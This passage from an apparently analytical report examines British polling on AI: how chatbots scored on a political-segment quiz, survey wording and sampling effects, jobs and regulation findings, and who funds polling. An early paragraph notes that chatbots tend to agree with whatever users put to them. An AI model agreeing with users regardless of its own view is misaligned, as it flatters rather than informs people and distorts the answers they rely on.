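This explanation works fairly well for the Incrementalist Left, a segment that dislikes conflict. It works less well for Progressive Activists, whom More in Common describes as uncompromising and often out of line with public opinion. Grok is also hard to explain this way, because More in Common found it more combative than the others, yet it fell into the same segment as Claude, which More in Common found careful and procedural.

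Chatbots tend to agree with whatever a user puts to them, which may also have affected the result. The other example More in Common gives is "big business takes advantage of ordinary people", and agreeing with either statement probably moves a respondent to the left. If much of the quiz is like this, an agreeable chatbot would look left-wing whatever its developers intended. More in Common does not report testing this by reversing half the statements, or testing its own explanation by comparing a model before and after its developers tuned it for public use.

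A single run is weak evidence of a chatbot's exact segment. Its answers vary somewhat at random and can change with the wording or order of questions, so a model near the boundary between the two left-leaning segments might land in the other one on a second attempt. More in Common doesn't give the model versions, the prompts or the number of runs, and companies often change their free versions.

The shared direction is harder to attribute to chance. If each chatbot's segment were drawn at random from the British population, the probability of all five landing in those two segments would be 0.33⁵, or about 0.4 per cent. The five are not really independent, since their developers use similar text and training methods, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. This result doesn't show whether the chatbots lean left in ordinary conversation, where few people ask them to agree or disagree with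 a list of statements about compassion and big business.

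## Other British surveys and the use of the polling in policy debate

In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to make the UK a global leader in AI. His government wanted public services and businesses to adopt the technology faster. More in Common's finding that the country's leaders give "world-leading AI" too much attention is a criticism of that ambition. But people in the same research also wanted a more efficient NHS, which the government hoped AI would help deliver. The finding came at least seven months after the plan was announced, so it can't have influenced the plan.

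There are few documented uses of More in Common's technology polling in policy debate. The clearest involves an earlier poll that seems to have had little to do with AI.

### "Computer says no"

On 24–27 January 2025, More in Common ran a poll about customer service, commissioned by the New Britain Project, a think tank. Anna McShane, the think tank's founding director, wrote the report, which gives no results on AI in government or elsewhere. Her closest reference to AI is a complaint in the introduction about chatbots that ask pointless questions. The full tables, linked from the New Britain Project's *Computer says no* page, would show whether the poll included an AI question that she left out.

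People most often found GP and NHS appointments frustrating, with 55 per cent calling them frustrating or extremely frustrating. The figure was 45 per cent for local councils and 32 per cent for energy suppliers, but only 12 per cent for airlines and holiday companies and 11 per cent for online shopping and deliveries. McShane attributes the differences to services improving more slowly when people can't go elsewhere. Energy customers can switch, but she suggests suppliers compete more on price than on service.

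Her most striking number is that Britons lose 1.52 billion hours a year to inefficient systems. It comes from people's own estimates of the time they waste, which average between 28 and 41 minutes a week. Across about 54 million UK adults, that is 1.3 to 1.9 billion hours a year. People are also poor at remembering how long they spent on hold, so giving the figure to two decimal places is misleading.

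McShane's main political argument is that frustration with everyday services leads voters towards radical parties. Supporters of Reform UK and the Greens were the most frustrated, and Conservative voters were less so. That fits her argument, but people who already distrust institutions may judge the same service more harshly. Reform and Green supporters were also more frustrated with private companies, which suggests that some of the frustration is general discontent.

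None of her five recommendations requires AI. She wants a shared website platform for councils, more competition among their software suppliers, common data standards, a single login for local services, and the NHS App as the standard way to reach a GP. The poll shows that people find GP booking frustrating, but her account of what has gone wrong relies on other evidence, including a paper by Accurx, which sells software to GP surgeries. She also warns that putting a bad system online doesn't fix it, and presumably adding a chatbot wouldn't either.

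### Parliament and party events

On 25 April 2025, within a few months of the report's publication, a member of the House of Lords asked what the government made of the 1.52 billion figure and its effect on productivity. According to Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2025), which reproduces the exchange, the government replied on 12 May that it knew of the claim, and pointed out that the number came from multiplying a weekly average across the adult population. It didn't endorse the figure. It said it was developing its own measure of the "time tax" on individuals, as it had already planned in a digital government blueprint in January. There is no sign that the report changed policy.

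The figure's meaning also changed. McShane was counting time people waste on poor customer service, whereas the Lords question described it as time spent on "personal administration", which would include an hour spent on a tax return that went smoothly.

Some of the polling was for political events. One was the Labour Digital panel in Parliament, which probably used the same research as More in Common's technology page. More in Common also ran a poll for the telecoms company VodafoneThree between 31 July and 2 August 2026, for an event at Reform UK's conference. The event was called "Barriers to Investment: Can Britain unlock its digital future?", so AI may have been a small part of it or none.

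### Risks and benefits in other surveys

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster, ran a larger survey aimed at the same policymakers. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) reports that 39 per cent of UK adults see AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent see it as an opportunity. Ipsos surveyed 3,727 people for the report between 30 May and 4 June 2025.

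The national press reported the result. The Independent's *Starmer’s AI push at risk from public scepticism, think tank warns* described the economic question correctly at the top, but then said that 39 per cent of Britons "see AI as a threat" without mentioning the economy, which makes the public sound more hostile than it was. The same survey found opinion finely balanced on AI's effect on people personally. Among those aged 45 to 54, for example, 29 per cent saw mainly a risk and 27 per cent mainly an opportunity.

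More in Common's more positive figures don't contradict this. They are about everyday technology that people can judge from experience, whereas Ipsos asked about economic effects that mostly haven't happened yet. The two organisations also give ministers similar advice. Gilbert and Zandermann want politicians to talk about specific uses, such as quicker medical appointments, and More in Common found that growth was a weak argument for AI.

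The answer options in a survey can matter as much as its subject. In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked adults in Great Britain whether AI brings more risks or more benefits, with the option of saying the two are equal. A King's College London project on people who limit their use of AI asked about the same balance that month and got much more decided answers. The innovation charity Nesta, working with the pollster Opinium, asked 2,050 people to choose between a negative and a positive statement about AI in the public sector.

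| Survey | Subject | Negative (%) | Positive (%) | Balanced, neither or unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert and Zandermann, mid-2025 | Risk or opportunity for the economy | 39 | 20 | 41 |
| ONS, June 2026 | More risks or more benefits | 38 | 13 | 48 |
| King's College London, June 2026 | More risks or more benefits | 52 | 34 | 14 |
| Nesta, undated | Use in the public sector | 41 | 29 | 30 |

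Sceptics outnumber optimists in every row, so that result doesn't seem to depend on the wording, but the size of the gap does. In June 2026 a newspaper could have reported that most Britons think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, or that fewer than four in ten do, and cited a reputable survey either way. Most of the difference probably comes from the ONS's middle option, which 43 per cent of people chose.

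Nesta's negative statement has a different problem, because people who chose it were agreeing both that AI is dangerous or unproven and that the public sector shouldn't use it. Someone who thinks AI is unproven but would welcome a careful trial has no good answer. That person could also tell More in Common, without contradiction, that AI should help doctors make diagnoses.

Ipsos also sampled differently, using its Knowledge Panel, which recruits people from randomly chosen addresses and includes people without internet access. Verian (2026), a research company that builds its panel from the Royal Mail's address database, says this kind of panel costs more than one anyone can join but usually gives better samples. Ipsos found that nearly half of UK adults hadn't used generative AI in the past year. An online-only poll like More in Common's might have found fewer non-users.

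*What does the public think about AI*, GovAI's review of surveys, warns that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing. Sampling can't explain the gap between Ipsos's economic and personal questions, though, because the same people answered both.

### Regulation and jobs

Other surveys cover regulation more directly than More in Common's. In November 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the organisations behind Sippy and colleagues' chapter, found that 72 per cent of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations were in place. Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, appeared before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in October 2025 to discuss digital government (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Her appearance shows that the institute has access to MPs, but not that the survey influenced them.

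King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that 66 per cent want close regulation of AI companies even if it slows development and innovation. Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults for this part of the study between 16 and 29 April 2026. The lower figure doesn't mean that support for regulation fell after 2024, because the earlier question asked only what would make people comfortable and didn't mention any drawback. The King's result is stronger evidence that people want regulation, since its question did mention one.

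The King's survey also has the figures on jobs that More in Common's page lacks. It found that 57 per cent of the public expect AI to cause widespread unemployment, and 22 per cent expect job losses fast enough to cause civil unrest. Among workers, 69 per cent worried about the economic effect of job losses, but only 38 per cent worried that AI would replace them personally. This may help explain why protecting jobs ranks so high among the priorities in More in Common's polling, even if most people feel fairly safe in their own jobs.

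Fifty-six per cent of respondents also agreed with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Only 25 per cent agreed with the World Economic Forum that AI will create twice as many jobs as it displaces by 2030. The word "could" may account for some of the gap, since it's easier to accept that something might happen than that it will. Survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they see can't account for such different answers.

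On government policy, 53 per cent supported guaranteed retraining, and the same share supported a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, with the money going to retraining. YouGov asked about a tax on AI without linking it to retraining, and found 47 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against. Reform voters were split, with 34 per cent in favour and 31 per cent against.

### Has opinion changed?

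The King's jobs survey is the first in a planned series, so it can't show a trend yet, but the other King's project can. Between October 2023 and June 2026, the share of people who thought AI brings more risks than benefits rose from 48 to 52 per cent, while the share who saw more benefits fell from 38 to 34 per cent. These changes are small for a period in which AI improved a great deal. If each survey had 2,000 respondents, a difference of about 3 points could be chance, so a 4-point change would only just count as real.

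More recent reports suggest that worry grew during 2026. YouGov published an article on rising worry in September, and Ipsos (2026) reported record anxiety about technology in Britain the same month. A few weeks later, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons weren't fans of the big AI firms. If September's warnings about AI contributed to this mood, it could ease once they get less news coverage.

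Use of AI has apparently grown as well, which is awkward for the common theory that use builds trust and trust encourages use. Gilbert and Zandermann, who describe this spiral, found that only 26 per cent of weekly users see AI as a risk to society, compared with 56 per cent of non-users. In mid-2025, 23 per cent of workers used generative AI at work at least weekly, and 19 per cent of adults used it regularly in their personal lives. By autumn 2026, half of Britons used AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

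The questions and samples differ, so the growth in use may be smaller than it looks. But if using AI builds trust, public worry should have fallen as more people took it up, and it seems to have risen. Perhaps the early users already liked AI, and later users took it up because their employer adopted it or their phone came with it. Use and trust could still reinforce each other in individuals if bad news about AI outweighed that effect nationally.

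### Who pays for the polling

The two polls for Google DeepMind are the clearest case of a client with a stake in the answers. More in Common polled workers in four countries between 21 May and 11 June 2026, and scientists between 27 July and 11 August. Its archive has tables for both polls and for the Grok poll of 10–13 January 2026, whose title names no client. The archive's list gives the three polls' titles and dates but not their findings.

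People usually worry more about the choice of questions in commissioned polls than about falsified numbers. A pollster could, hypothetically, ask scientists how many hours a week AI saves them, or how many they spend checking its mistakes. Both questions are fair and could get accurate answers, but an AI company would much rather publicise the answers to the first. Clients also choose whom to survey. Scientists and office workers who use AI every day may well be more positive about it than the public, and a careless headline could present their views as everyone's.

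More in Common's marketing shows why clients pay for its research. It says on its home page that research on obesity gave Nesta "an evidence base to be heard by the government". Another project listed there, on pylons and the electricity grid, is titled "Maximising support for grid infrastructure". A client that wants to win people over needs to know what they object to, so this kind of research can be accurate. The client's interest is more likely to affect which results it publishes.

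Published data tables are a good safeguard against some of this. They expose leading questions and show whether the client left an inconvenient result out of its press release. Anyone can look up the survey wording on GP appointments in "Computer says no", for example, but not the wording on lethal drones in the technology research, where it matters much more. Tables can't show which questions nobody asked, and they don't cover research that stays private. More in Common says its public list of focus groups leaves out those that clients commission for internal use. A company could therefore test several arguments in private and pay for a public poll only on the one that worked.

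Other kinds of funding reduce these problems but don't remove them. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* says that philanthropy paid for its work and that no funder influenced what it examined or found. But funders still decide which projects to support, and an organisation can have strong views of its own without a client. The Tony Blair Institute, for example, published its survey in a paper about how to speed up AI adoption.
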